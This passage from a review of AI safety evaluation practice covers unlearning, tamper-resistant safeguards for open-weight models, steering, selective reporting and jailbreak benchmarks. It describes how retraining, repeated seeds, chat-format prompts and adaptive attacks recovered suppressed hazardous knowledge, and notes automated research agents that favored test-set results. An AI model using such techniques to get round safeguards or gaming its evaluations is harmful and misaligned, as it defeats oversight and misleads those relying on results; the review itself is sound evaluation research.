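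The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survives, because guessing also earns points. Suppose the original model answers 65% of questions correctly. A model that had lost all the knowledge being tested would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 57%, so about 80% of the original model's lead over guessing would have survived.

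The two simpler methods, gradient difference and wrong-answer training, did much better on a fourth dataset. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught the model the birth years, and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for both simpler methods but high again for RMU. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, as it should have after being taught, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would produce.

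The claim of removal therefore held up fairly well for recently taught facts but failed for knowledge from original training, which is the kind that matters for weapons. Deeb and Roger suspect that later training makes relatively shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) surveys unlearning benchmarks and lists five that first teach the model the facts it must forget, including the widely used TOFU and MUSE. The difference could affect many papers, because a method tested only on those benchmarks may have been tested only on the easier problem.

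Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect hidden knowledge. They built a model that they knew still contained a set of birth years but answered only 35% of questions about them correctly. The test brought accuracy back to 83%. Passing the test does not prove that the knowledge is gone, because if each fact were hidden separately, retraining on some would not expose the others.

### Eight unlearning methods with equal tuning

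As in other areas, unlearning methods have been tested on only some of the available benchmarks. Dorna and colleagues note that RMU's designers introduced it only for WMDP, and that UNDIAL, another method, had not been implemented on any of the three most popular benchmarks. They ran eight methods on TOFU, which asks a model to forget facts about fictional authors, and gave each 27 tuning trials.

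They scored forgetting, privacy and usefulness from 0 to 1. The privacy score is high when a model treats the forgotten material the way a model never trained on it would. The last column is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the facts | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
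| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff, the gradient difference method from Deeb and Roger's study, ranks first on forgetting but last overall. It scores 0.97, far above the 0.31 of a model that never learned the facts. The treated model is therefore abnormally bad at those questions, which reveals that someone tampered with it. A paper that reported only forgetting and usefulness could still have presented GradDiff as a strong method.

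The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. A plain average of the same three scores would move GradDiff from last place to second and drop RMU from second to about fourth, while SimNPO would stay first. Dorna and colleagues warn that other ranking schemes give very different orders, and that the rule for picking each method's best settings matters too.

SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, keeps a large lead over NPO even when both are tuned equally. This is one of the clearer cases of a newer method keeping its advantage in another team's comparison. However, nearly all of the lead comes from privacy, and NPO scores higher on forgetting.

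The same study also tested 12 of the metrics. The researchers trained 30 models on the target facts and 30 without them, then measured how often each metric could tell apart a random pair, one from each group. ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, did so 79% of the time, and Truth Ratio did so 95% of the time. The researchers also compressed unlearned models to lower numerical precision, which cannot add knowledge and so should not change a finding that unlearning succeeded. Two metrics based on guessing whether a text was in the training data told the pairs apart 93% of the time but scored only 0.48 out of 1 for stability under compression. A team could report success using one of these metrics, then find that the result no longer holds when a user compresses the model to run on a cheaper computer. The models in these metric tests were all versions of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

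### Tamper-resistance and the effect of repeat runs

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so its developer cannot rely on filters or monitoring. Tamper-resistant methods try to make safeguards survive retraining. RepNoise trains a model to turn its activations for harmful content into noise. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) first applies unlearning, then trains the model against simulated retraining attacks to keep real attacks from restoring the unlearned knowledge.

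The original results looked strong. RepNoise's designers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples, although they noted that some training settings broke the defense. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested TAR against 28 retraining attacks of up to 5,000 steps. After the attacks, the TAR model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions averaged 31.3%, compared with 57% to 60% for four other methods and 70.5% for the undefended model.

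Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested both methods under the threat models their designers had stated. They first reran the original attacks with the designers' code, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code had always used the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result every time.

Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published figures fell within the range of their results, so a plain replication would have confirmed the papers. But in two of the three settings tested on RepNoise, the most harmful run produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR's designers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the best of Qi and colleagues' five runs, accuracy exceeded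 60% for each of the three attacks.

A real attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best model, so testing the attack only once can understate the risk. If an attack works one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it.

### Changes to software, data and prompts

Attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a standard training library instead of the designers' own code, or when they made modest changes to the training settings. The altered attacks needed about as much computation as the originals.

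The data used to train the RepNoise defense, the attack data and the test questions had overlapped heavily. When Qi and colleagues used separate attack and test data, they found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models. They also retrained both defended models on material with none of the restricted content, and much of the restricted behavior returned, which suggests that neither method had removed it.

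The first public TAR model failed even without retraining. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in the benchmark's plain format, but above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers.

The original tests had also missed side effects. Tamirisa and colleagues measured the usefulness of the biology safeguard with MMLU, where TAR cost about 11 points in the re-test. Qi and colleagues added more benchmarks, with these results for the corrected model that TAR's designers later released:

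| Benchmark | Undefended | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model often produced gibberish, even for a question such as "What is microbiology?" The safeguard against one danger also made the model answer other kinds of harmful requests more often. MMLU may have missed most of the damage because it only requires a model to pick an option, whereas arithmetic and programming require it to write coherent text.

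Averaging across the attacks hid another weakness. TAR's designers had found that a form of retraining that requires less compute defeated TAR, but only two of the 28 original attacks used it, so they had little effect on the average.

### The response from TAR's designers

Qi and colleagues contacted both teams to check that they had implemented the methods correctly. TAR's designers independently found that biology material had contaminated the data the model was supposed to retain. They released a corrected model and asked Qi and colleagues to use it, so most of the re-test results come from that version. Its score no longer jumped in the chat format, so that failure seems to have been fixable, but it became worse at answering harmless biology questions.

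Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) also narrowed their claim in the final version of their paper, from TAR withstanding "thousands" of retraining steps to "hundreds". They repeated each attack with three seeds, published the result for every attack, and thanked several of the re-testers for useful discussions.

Accuracy averaged 35.2% across all 26 attacks on the biology safeguard, but the individual results are more informative. Eighteen attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. RMU never scored below 54% under the same attacks. The claim that TAR resists more retraining attacks than earlier methods therefore holds up, but TAR does not resist retraining in general.

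The published figures are averages over three seeds. A score of 43% could come from three partial recoveries, or from one run at 70% and two near 30%, and an attacker would much prefer the second case. The best evidence for TAR comes from its chemistry and cybersecurity versions, where the highest scores after any attack were 38% and 36%, compared with 48% and 46% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues could not check these two versions because the designers had released only the biology version at the time of the re-test.

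### Later tests of open-weight safeguards

Deeb and Roger reached the same conclusion about RepNoise with a different test. After they tried many training settings, the defended model recovered about as much accuracy as the original model had after retraining. Because the two teams used different methods, their results together are stronger evidence than either result alone.

Newer defenses have had similar problems. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that current safeguards fail against simple, well-known strategies that earlier evaluations had not systematically tried. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) argues that resistance to harmful retraining is too narrow a test, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can also manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources. TAR's threat model explicitly excluded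 prompt attacks, so this criticism challenges the usefulness of TAR's claim rather than its accuracy.

The most promising exception is to avoid teaching the model dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering such material out of the pretraining data and presents this as a tamper-resistant safeguard. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this the biggest advance in the area, although its author still considers the barriers to misuse "frighteningly low". There is good reason to expect filtering to hold up better than unlearning, because an attacker has to supply knowledge the model never had instead of recovering knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. This argument rests on the method's design, and a re-test in which another team tries to break the safeguard would be stronger evidence.

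### Steering methods and simple baselines

To steer a model, a researcher has to know which pattern of activations corresponds to a given concept. One way to look for these patterns is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to describe the model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept a person can name, such as weddings or deception, and that turning it up or down will change the model's behavior accordingly.

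If someone turns up a model's feature for weddings and the model starts talking about weddings, the demonstration shows that the steering method works. It doesn't compare the method with easier ways of doing the same thing, such as asking the model to talk about weddings. An adaptive attack would not provide this comparison, since nobody in the demonstration is trying to resist the steering.

*AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' features may still have had some effect, but someone who only wanted to change the model's behavior had better options.

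In *Steering LLMs?*, which they describe as a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, the autoencoders performed nearly as well on AxBench as LoRA, a low-compute form of retraining used as a baseline. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from choosing the wrong features or labeling them badly, rather than from the autoencoders themselves.

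Both results can be right because they concern different questions. Someone with labeled examples of a concept can use them to find a good feature, but could also use them to train a LoRA, which did at least as well. Sparse autoencoders would have a clearer advantage if they found useful features without such examples. There is some evidence for this, since Jørgensen and Hansen report that the parts of their procedure based only on interpretability also picked features that affected behavior as expected from the features' labels.

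The exchange also shows that a re-test can be unfair to a method. If the method is poorly configured, its baselines look too strong, just as a defense looks too strong when it is tested against a weak attack. Dorna and colleagues guarded against poor configuration by giving every unlearning method the same number of tuning trials.

The choice of dataset also matters when evaluating sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests them for probing on many datasets. On one, scores across methods and settings range from 0.991 to 1.000, so any of them would look excellent. On another, they range from 0.551 to 0.856. Tests on only the easy kind of dataset could not distinguish a useful probe from an unnecessary one.

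Simple baselines are also revealing in unlearning. The TAR team devised two simple methods for comparison, one of which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. After the 26 attacks on biology knowledge, models protected by these methods averaged 65.8% and 66.0%, while RMU averaged 64.9%, so RMU's more elaborate design improved resistance to retraining by about one percentage point.

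### Which gaps routine tests would have caught

The gaps differ between the three families, and so does the effort needed to fill them.

| Method | Missing test | Result when added | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise and TAR | Repeat runs with new seeds | Best runs came close to the undefended model | Five runs instead of one |
| First TAR model | Normal chat format | Biology accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45% | A reworded prompt |
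| TAR | Wider usefulness tests | Arithmetic accuracy fell from 74% to 5% | Public benchmarks |
| Sparse autoencoders for steering | Simple baselines | Baselines did better | Little beyond the original experiment |
| RMU | Prompt attack adapted to the method | Biology accuracy rose from 30% to 54% | A new attack |
| RMU and two simpler methods | Held-out facts after retraining | At least 88% recovery of facts from original training | New datasets and many training runs |

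Routine checks would have caught most of the problems in tamper-resistance, and steering evaluations also lacked a routine check. Problems in unlearning were harder to catch because RMU had already withstood a standard attack and passed a standard probing test, both run by its designers. Someone had to invent a better test, as with the twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses that failed only when attackers adapted to them.

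Even the routine checks need more runs than the re-tests used. If an attack works in one run out of five on average, a team that tries it five times will see no success about a third of the time, and it would need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

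## Why authors test and compare selectively

The repeat runs missing from the TAR and RepNoise papers would have taken few resources, while someone had to invent the prompt attack that weakened RMU before anyone could test it, so one explanation is unlikely to cover both omissions. Cost, vague goals, habit and the wish to publish can all lead authors to skip a test or leave out its result, and readers can't tell the reason from a blank cell in a results table.

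### Cost and difficulty

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models have made security tests harder to define and to run. In research on image classifiers, a typical rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. An attacker can usually send a language model any text, and success means a "harmful" response, which people define differently. Researchers also lack an agreed rule for what counts as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage may get harmful text without exposing any new weakness. Two teams can therefore disagree in good faith about whether a test belongs in the comparison grid.

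The choice of judge can also favor a defense. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense could use the judge as a filter and reject every response the judge would label harmful. The defense would then get a perfect score regardless of its real strength. A team could do this without meaning to cheat, since filtering and judging both require a good classifier of harmful text.

Strong attacks also take work, much of it manual. Rando and colleagues explain that text comes in discrete units, so the gradient methods that break image classifiers are less effective on language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that a useful check on tests of image classifiers doesn't work for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, so if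 a defense survives such an attack, the test is flawed. Automated attacks on language models often fail even against undefended models, so a team may not notice that its attack is weak.

To compare its method with a rival's, a team also needs the rival's code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, used a language model to look for code in more than 55,000 papers from five leading conferences. By their count, about 47% of the 2025 papers had downloadable training or test code. Having the code is often not enough. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI and security. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), only 298 of the papers came with code or other materials, fewer than half of those packages ran, and only a fifth of the tested repositories reproduced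 the published results.

The alternative is to rebuild the rival method from its description. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Raff tried this for 255 machine learning papers without looking at the original code. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Comparing a defense with five rivals may therefore take far more work than comparing it with two.

Cost leaves much of this selectivity unexplained, though. Schwinn and colleagues note that later teams often broke image defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out. Adaptive attacks have also become easier to build since 2025, because AI coding assistants and teams of AI agents can now do much of the work. And a tight budget limits how many tests a team runs, but it doesn't determine which ones the team chooses.

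### Habit and lack of awareness

Many teams probably use weak baselines because they copy earlier papers. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) suggests that such baselines can spread when researchers reuse an experimental design without questioning it. The first team may have had a bad reason for choosing one, but later teams may only have wanted to report the same comparisons as earlier papers.

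A survey of authors gives some support to this explanation. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers that apply machine learning to security problems such as detecting malware. It checked for ten faults, including poor baselines and unsuitable threat models, and found at least three in every paper. The researchers then contacted 135 of the papers' authors, and 49 replied.

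All 49 respondents accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the faults, and on average they accepted 2.77. Most agreed that their community was not sufficiently aware of these problems. They thought some faults, such as unsuitable performance measures, were easy to avoid, but that others, including poor baselines and unsuitable threat models, took more effort. Their answers support both effort and lack of awareness as explanations.

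The survey is weaker evidence against deliberate selection. Its questions covered whether a fault affected the paper, how common it was and how easy it was to avoid, but not whether authors had left out unwelcome results. Authors replied for only 13 of the 30 papers, and anyone who had hidden a bad result would have good reason to blame a lack of awareness.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports a similar audit of 72 papers on language models and security. The papers discussed only about 16% of the problems that reviewers found or thought likely. The auditors interpret this partly as a lack of awareness, but it could also be concealment. In 53 of the papers, the authors did not identify their models precisely enough for others to find the same version, and none of them discussed this. Omitting a version number makes a result harder to check but does not improve the score, so carelessness is a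 likelier cause than concealment. The averaging errors in the software security audit also suggest carelessness, since they never gave a paper a meaningful advantage. If authors so often leave out details when they gain nothing by it, some of the missing tests are probably careless omissions too.

### Incentives

A researcher who wants to publish a defense has little to gain from testing it against one more attack. If the defense holds, the highest attack success rate reported against it stays the same, and if it fails, the paper may lose its main claim. An attack paper needs only one convincing success. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that this difference makes attacks easier to publish, because people expect a defense to work across many models and attackers while keeping the system useful.

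To see whether the literature leans toward attacks, Zhang classified papers cited in 16 systematizations (reviews that organize the research on a topic) and used counts from another 21 surveys. The table's last row totals Zhang's published figures for the 15 surveys with a usable ratio.

| Papers cited | Attack | Defense | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 systematizations, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
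| Those published at security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| Those published at AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| 15 surveys, duplicates not removed | 627 | 374 | 1.68 |

Zhang reports an average ratio of 2.15 for the surveys, which is higher than 1.68 because averaging ratios gives extra weight to lopsided surveys. For example, two surveys with ratios of 2 to 1 and 1 to 2 would average 1.25, even if together they contained equal numbers of attacks and defenses.

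The overall ratio for the systematizations also depends heavily on which ones Zhang included. Counting duplicates, their bibliographies contain 1.40 attack papers per defense paper. Removing just one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10. If a review of defenses with mathematical guarantees is removed instead, the ratio rises to 1.92. The direction of the imbalance is more reliable than its size, since 12 of the 16 systematizations in Zhang's table cite more attacks than defenses (Zhang's text says 11).

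Zhang warns that these counts reflect how reviewers select and present the field, not its total output, and may miss research on broader topics such as safety and alignment. Zhang also considers whether the imbalance arises because researchers need to understand attacks before they can design good defenses, or because companies keep their defenses secret.

The counts are only indirect evidence about incentives. They don't show how many attack and defense papers were submitted, so security conferences may favor attacks or may just receive more of them. Even if conferences do favor attacks, defense designers might respond by testing more thoroughly to satisfy skeptical reviewers, rather than by avoiding difficult tests. Attack papers can be selective too. Zhang cites attacks that reconstruct private training data. These attacks often work best when each model update comes from a single example,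 which is a much easier case than most real systems would present.

Schwinn and colleagues attribute much of the past lack of progress on robustness to researchers putting better benchmark numbers ahead of rigorous evaluation, and they think language model researchers are repeating the mistake. In their view, researchers now put too much emphasis on record attack results against companies' closed models, which other teams can't reliably reproduce because the companies may change the models.

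Schwinn and colleagues also object to benchmarks that combine different goals in one score. Some safety benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but not every developer trains its models to refuse such requests. A model may therefore score badly because of a design choice, even if attacks barely change its behavior. A vague goal such as "safety" also lets authors choose among many defensible tests after seeing the results. This is a plausible account of how poor objectives and selective comparison reinforce each other, but Schwinn and colleagues base it on the history of the field and did not measure authors' motives.

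### Questionable research practices

Some choices go beyond responding to incentives and make a comparison misleading. Researchers have names for several of them:

- *Baseline hacking* means choosing weak rivals for comparison.
- *Baseline nerfing* means tuning the rivals less carefully than the new method.
- *Subset hacking* means trying different parts of a benchmark until the new method wins.

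A team can nerf a baseline by accident if it spends months tuning its own method and then runs the baseline with default settings. Subset hacking is much harder to do by accident, because it requires seeing the scores first. Baseline hacking falls in between, since a reader can't tell whether a team looked for a weak baseline or copied one from an earlier paper.

The closest counts of how often authors test or compare selectively come from other fields. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations for fluids. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93% of the 82 articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim also found articles that gave running times for some equations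 but not others, and articles that used a stronger baseline in the main text than in the abstract. The second practice is unusually good evidence of selective presentation, because the authors had the less flattering comparison and left it out of the abstract.

Misconduct appears to be much rarer than questionable practice. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites Fanelli's meta-analysis of 18 surveys of scientists. About 2% admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, while up to 33.7% admitted to other questionable practices. Both figures may be too low because people are reluctant to confess, and neither is specific to AI safety.

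### Unreported trials on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, provides more direct evidence that developers run trials they don't report. A visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns these votes into scores. The scores measure how much people like the responses, not how safe they are. But the site, unlike a results table, let outsiders see some of the models that developers had tested without publishing a score.

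Chatbot Arena let a developer test several versions of a model privately and have a score published only for the one it released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google.

Publishing only the best score among several versions of a model can inflate that score even if all the versions are equally good, because scores contain random error. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

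Versions of a model also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is a sensible use of testing. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, as they acknowledge in the paper.

The site's operators dispute both the size of the effect and the charge of favoritism. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and say it disappears as new votes arrive. They also say their policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs during the period they studied, but those labs may not have known about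 the option, may not have wanted it or may have had fewer versions to test.

LMArena has the stronger argument on one point, the simulation that Singh and colleagues used to illustrate much larger gains. Its operators object that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The estimates of 11 and 20 points are easier to reconcile, because more votes leave less random error to inflate the winner's score.

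The programmer Simon Willison criticized an earlier reply from the operators for not addressing the main complaint, that a developer could submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score. Their longer response addresses it. They promised that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, they would mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

Neither side denies that developers tested models whose scores stayed private. The site allowed this, and developers have good reasons to test unfinished models. The case therefore shows that selective reporting can become routine without misconduct, but not how common it is in safety papers.

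### How to tell the explanations apart

Published numbers are poor evidence of what authors left out. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that simple forms of selective reporting can produce exactly the same pattern of results as honest reporting of larger effects. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence from earlier in the research process.

If authors registered a test plan before seeing any results, comparing it with the final table would show which tests they dropped or added. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* describes a related comparison in psychology. Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of results were positive in ordinary papers, compared with 44% in Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Selection probably explains much of that gap, though researchers may also choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

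With complete run logs, readers could tell whether authors never ran a test or ran it and left it out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Both systems favored experiments with strong test results, even when results on the training or validation data were weak. They did so because a built-in scoring rule had access to test results, so this kind of bias doesn't require an intention to mislead. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers detected research flaws with 51% accuracy, about as well as guessing. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

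Logs are less useful if authors control them. Keita and Homan point out that an author can edit a log or share only the favorable runs, and that a registered plan does not prove which run produced the published numbers. They propose an independent record of every run, including failures, but acknowledge that it would miss experiments that authors ran outside the system.

A log can show that a team never ran the PAIR attack, but someone still has to ask the team why. In a survey of American psychologists cited by *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020), 63% of respondents admitted to not reporting all their outcomes, and 46% admitted to selectively reporting studies that "worked". *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argued that researchers could easily run a similar survey in machine learning. In an anonymous survey, safety researchers could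 report whether they had skipped an attack because of its cost, because they had not thought of it, or because they expected their defense to fail.

Auditors could check those answers against early drafts. If an attack appears in a draft but not in the published table, the authors knew about it and had probably run it. They may still have removed it to save space, because they found a bug, or because reviewers asked for changes. With enough drafts, an auditor could compare the removed results with the published ones. If the method did much worse in the removed tests, selection would be the more likely explanation. If the results were similar, the authors more likely cut tests to save space.

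## Shared benchmarks and coverage requirements

Readers can seldom find out why an author left out a test. They could still get more complete comparisons if researchers agreed on common tests, or if conferences and funders required authors to run certain tests and explain any they skipped. Researchers who study image classifiers have had a common test since 2020. The proposed requirements are mostly untried.

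### RobustBench and AutoAttack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard for image classifiers meant to withstand adversarial alterations. To make entries comparable, it fixes the image datasets, the amount by which an attacker may alter each image, and the attack itself. The attack, AutoAttack, runs four methods in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. An image therefore counts toward a classifier's score only if all four methods fail on it, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so a team can't weaken it by choosing poor settings. The maintainers also run it themselves instead of accepting figures from the classifiers' designers.

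The leaderboard grew to more than 120 evaluations. Almost all the models had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported. An earlier project, RobustML, had collected designers' claims and relied on outsiders to submit attacks, but it received too few.

To test every entry the same way, RobustBench's maintainers had to exclude classifiers that give an attacker no usable gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem for each image. Attacks on these have to be tailored, and Croce and colleagues write that tailored evaluations "can hardly be standardized". The maintainers chose reliable testing over full coverage, and they acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. The restriction is large enough to rule out both thermometer encoding and the defense that randomly resized each image, which tailored attacks had broken in 2018.

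The leaderboard still allows adaptive attacks on the defenses it accepts. AutoAttack raises a warning when its result may be unreliable, and the maintainers then attack the model adaptively. A separate column lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. For the top three entries on one dataset, that figure was at most 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's. This is only weak evidence that AutoAttack is nearly as strong as a tailored attack, because the lower figures came from the designers' own tests, which combined AutoAttack with one other method.

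Other researchers have since found gaps in the standard. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch nearly all the images that AutoAttack alters, and that the attack is less effective on higher-resolution images. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench lists no undefended models, so readers can't see how much a defense reduces ordinary accuracy.

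*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) replaced AutoAttack with two simpler attacks because AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. The paper explains the change and reports results under both protocols, so readers can assess the departure from the standard. Two of its setups improved robustness under the simpler attacks but not under AutoAttack (the differences were not statistically significant).

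### Shared tests for jailbreaks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both date from 2024. The *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") on prompt security, a recent review of 272 studies, counts 32 models and 18 attacks but only one defense in HarmBench's own experiments. JailbreakBench's experiments had four models, four attacks and five defenses. Another recent *SoK*, on jailbreak robustness, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluate attacks only by attack success rate (ASR). The designer of a new defense can therefore reuse many existing attacks but will find few results for competing defenses, and often no results for usefulness.

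*JailbreakBench* (2024) accepts any attack or defense, including adaptive attacks, and scores them all with the same metrics. It also archives the jailbreak prompts that attacks have produced. This makes average-case testing much cheaper, and a team without its own GPUs can test a defense through cloud services. However, a prompt archived before a defense existed is a static attack on that defense, so a team that wants to make a worst-case claim still has to build its own adaptive attack.

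*AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolkit that standardizes more of the procedure. The toolkit includes 12 attacks, two sets of harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, and a companion package with 13 judges from earlier work. The package warns users when their judge settings differ from the original ones. The toolkit also records the effort used to find an attack prompt separately from the effort used to sample responses, which makes it easier to compare attacks that divide this effort differently, such as GCG and Best-of-N.

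Shared code can also correct errors that many teams would otherwise repeat. Attacks such as GCG search over tokens, the fragments a model divides text into. Some of the token sequences they find can't come from any text a user could type. In 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, the toolkit's stricter check caught impossible sequences that existing checks had missed. This and other fixes raised ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same attack, requests and model weights. A defense tested with the uncorrected code could therefore look stronger than it is. The toolkit does not yet directly support defenses added around a model, so it would be of limited use for testing a filter.

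### Measuring with and without an attack

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses a paired test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open-weight models the same 264 harmful prompts unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The same judges scored both sets of responses. The main measure is

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe-response rate without attack} - \text{safe-response rate under attack}$$

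Under attack, the average rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. For the three smallest models, the average increase was about 21 points. If the overall figure weights the eight models equally, the average change for the five larger models must have been about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest several explanations for the negative gaps. The models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, the judges may have made mistakes, or the models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Harmless requests rewritten in the same way would help test the last explanation, since a model that reacts only to the form of a prompt would refuse those too.

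The gap can mislead without the baseline rate, because a model that responds unsafely to half of all prompts with or without an attack has a gap of zero. The paired prompts measure the effect of the attack, but to measure the effect of a defense, a team has to run both sets of prompts on the same model with and without the defense.

The benchmark also covers only single messages of text. It excludes conversations, images and agents that use tools.

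### Whole suites and partial use

Nobody knows how often papers run a shared benchmark in full. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that no central record shows which safety benchmarks researchers use, so it relies on citations and GitHub stars. A citation doesn't show whether a team ran all, some or none of the tests.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and several were unsure whether anyone used their work. Those in companies said that their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. The sample is tiny, and the developers worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, so jailbreak benchmarks may be different. But *AdversariaLLM* also describes limited uptake of earlier attack toolkits, with new papers often relying on purpose-built code.

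Papers that report testing on AgentDojo can differ in how many attack cases they run. The benchmark has four suites of tasks: banking, travel, workspace and Slack, a workplace chat program. *SecOPD* (2026) and *PromptArmor* (2025) both use all four, but *SecOPD* counts 949 attack cases and *PromptArmor* counts 629, probably because the benchmark version changed. *SecOPD* lists 144 banking cases, 140 travel, 105 Slack and 560 workspace. If the banking, travel and Slack suites were the same size in *PromptArmor*, its workspace suite had 240 cases.

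Workspace would then make up 38% of the cases in the smaller version and 59% in the larger one. A defense with an ASR of 20% on workspace and 5% on everything else would have an overall ASR of 10.7% in the smaller version and 13.9% in the larger one, although the defense hasn't changed. Authors can prevent this confusion by naming the version and reporting each suite separately.

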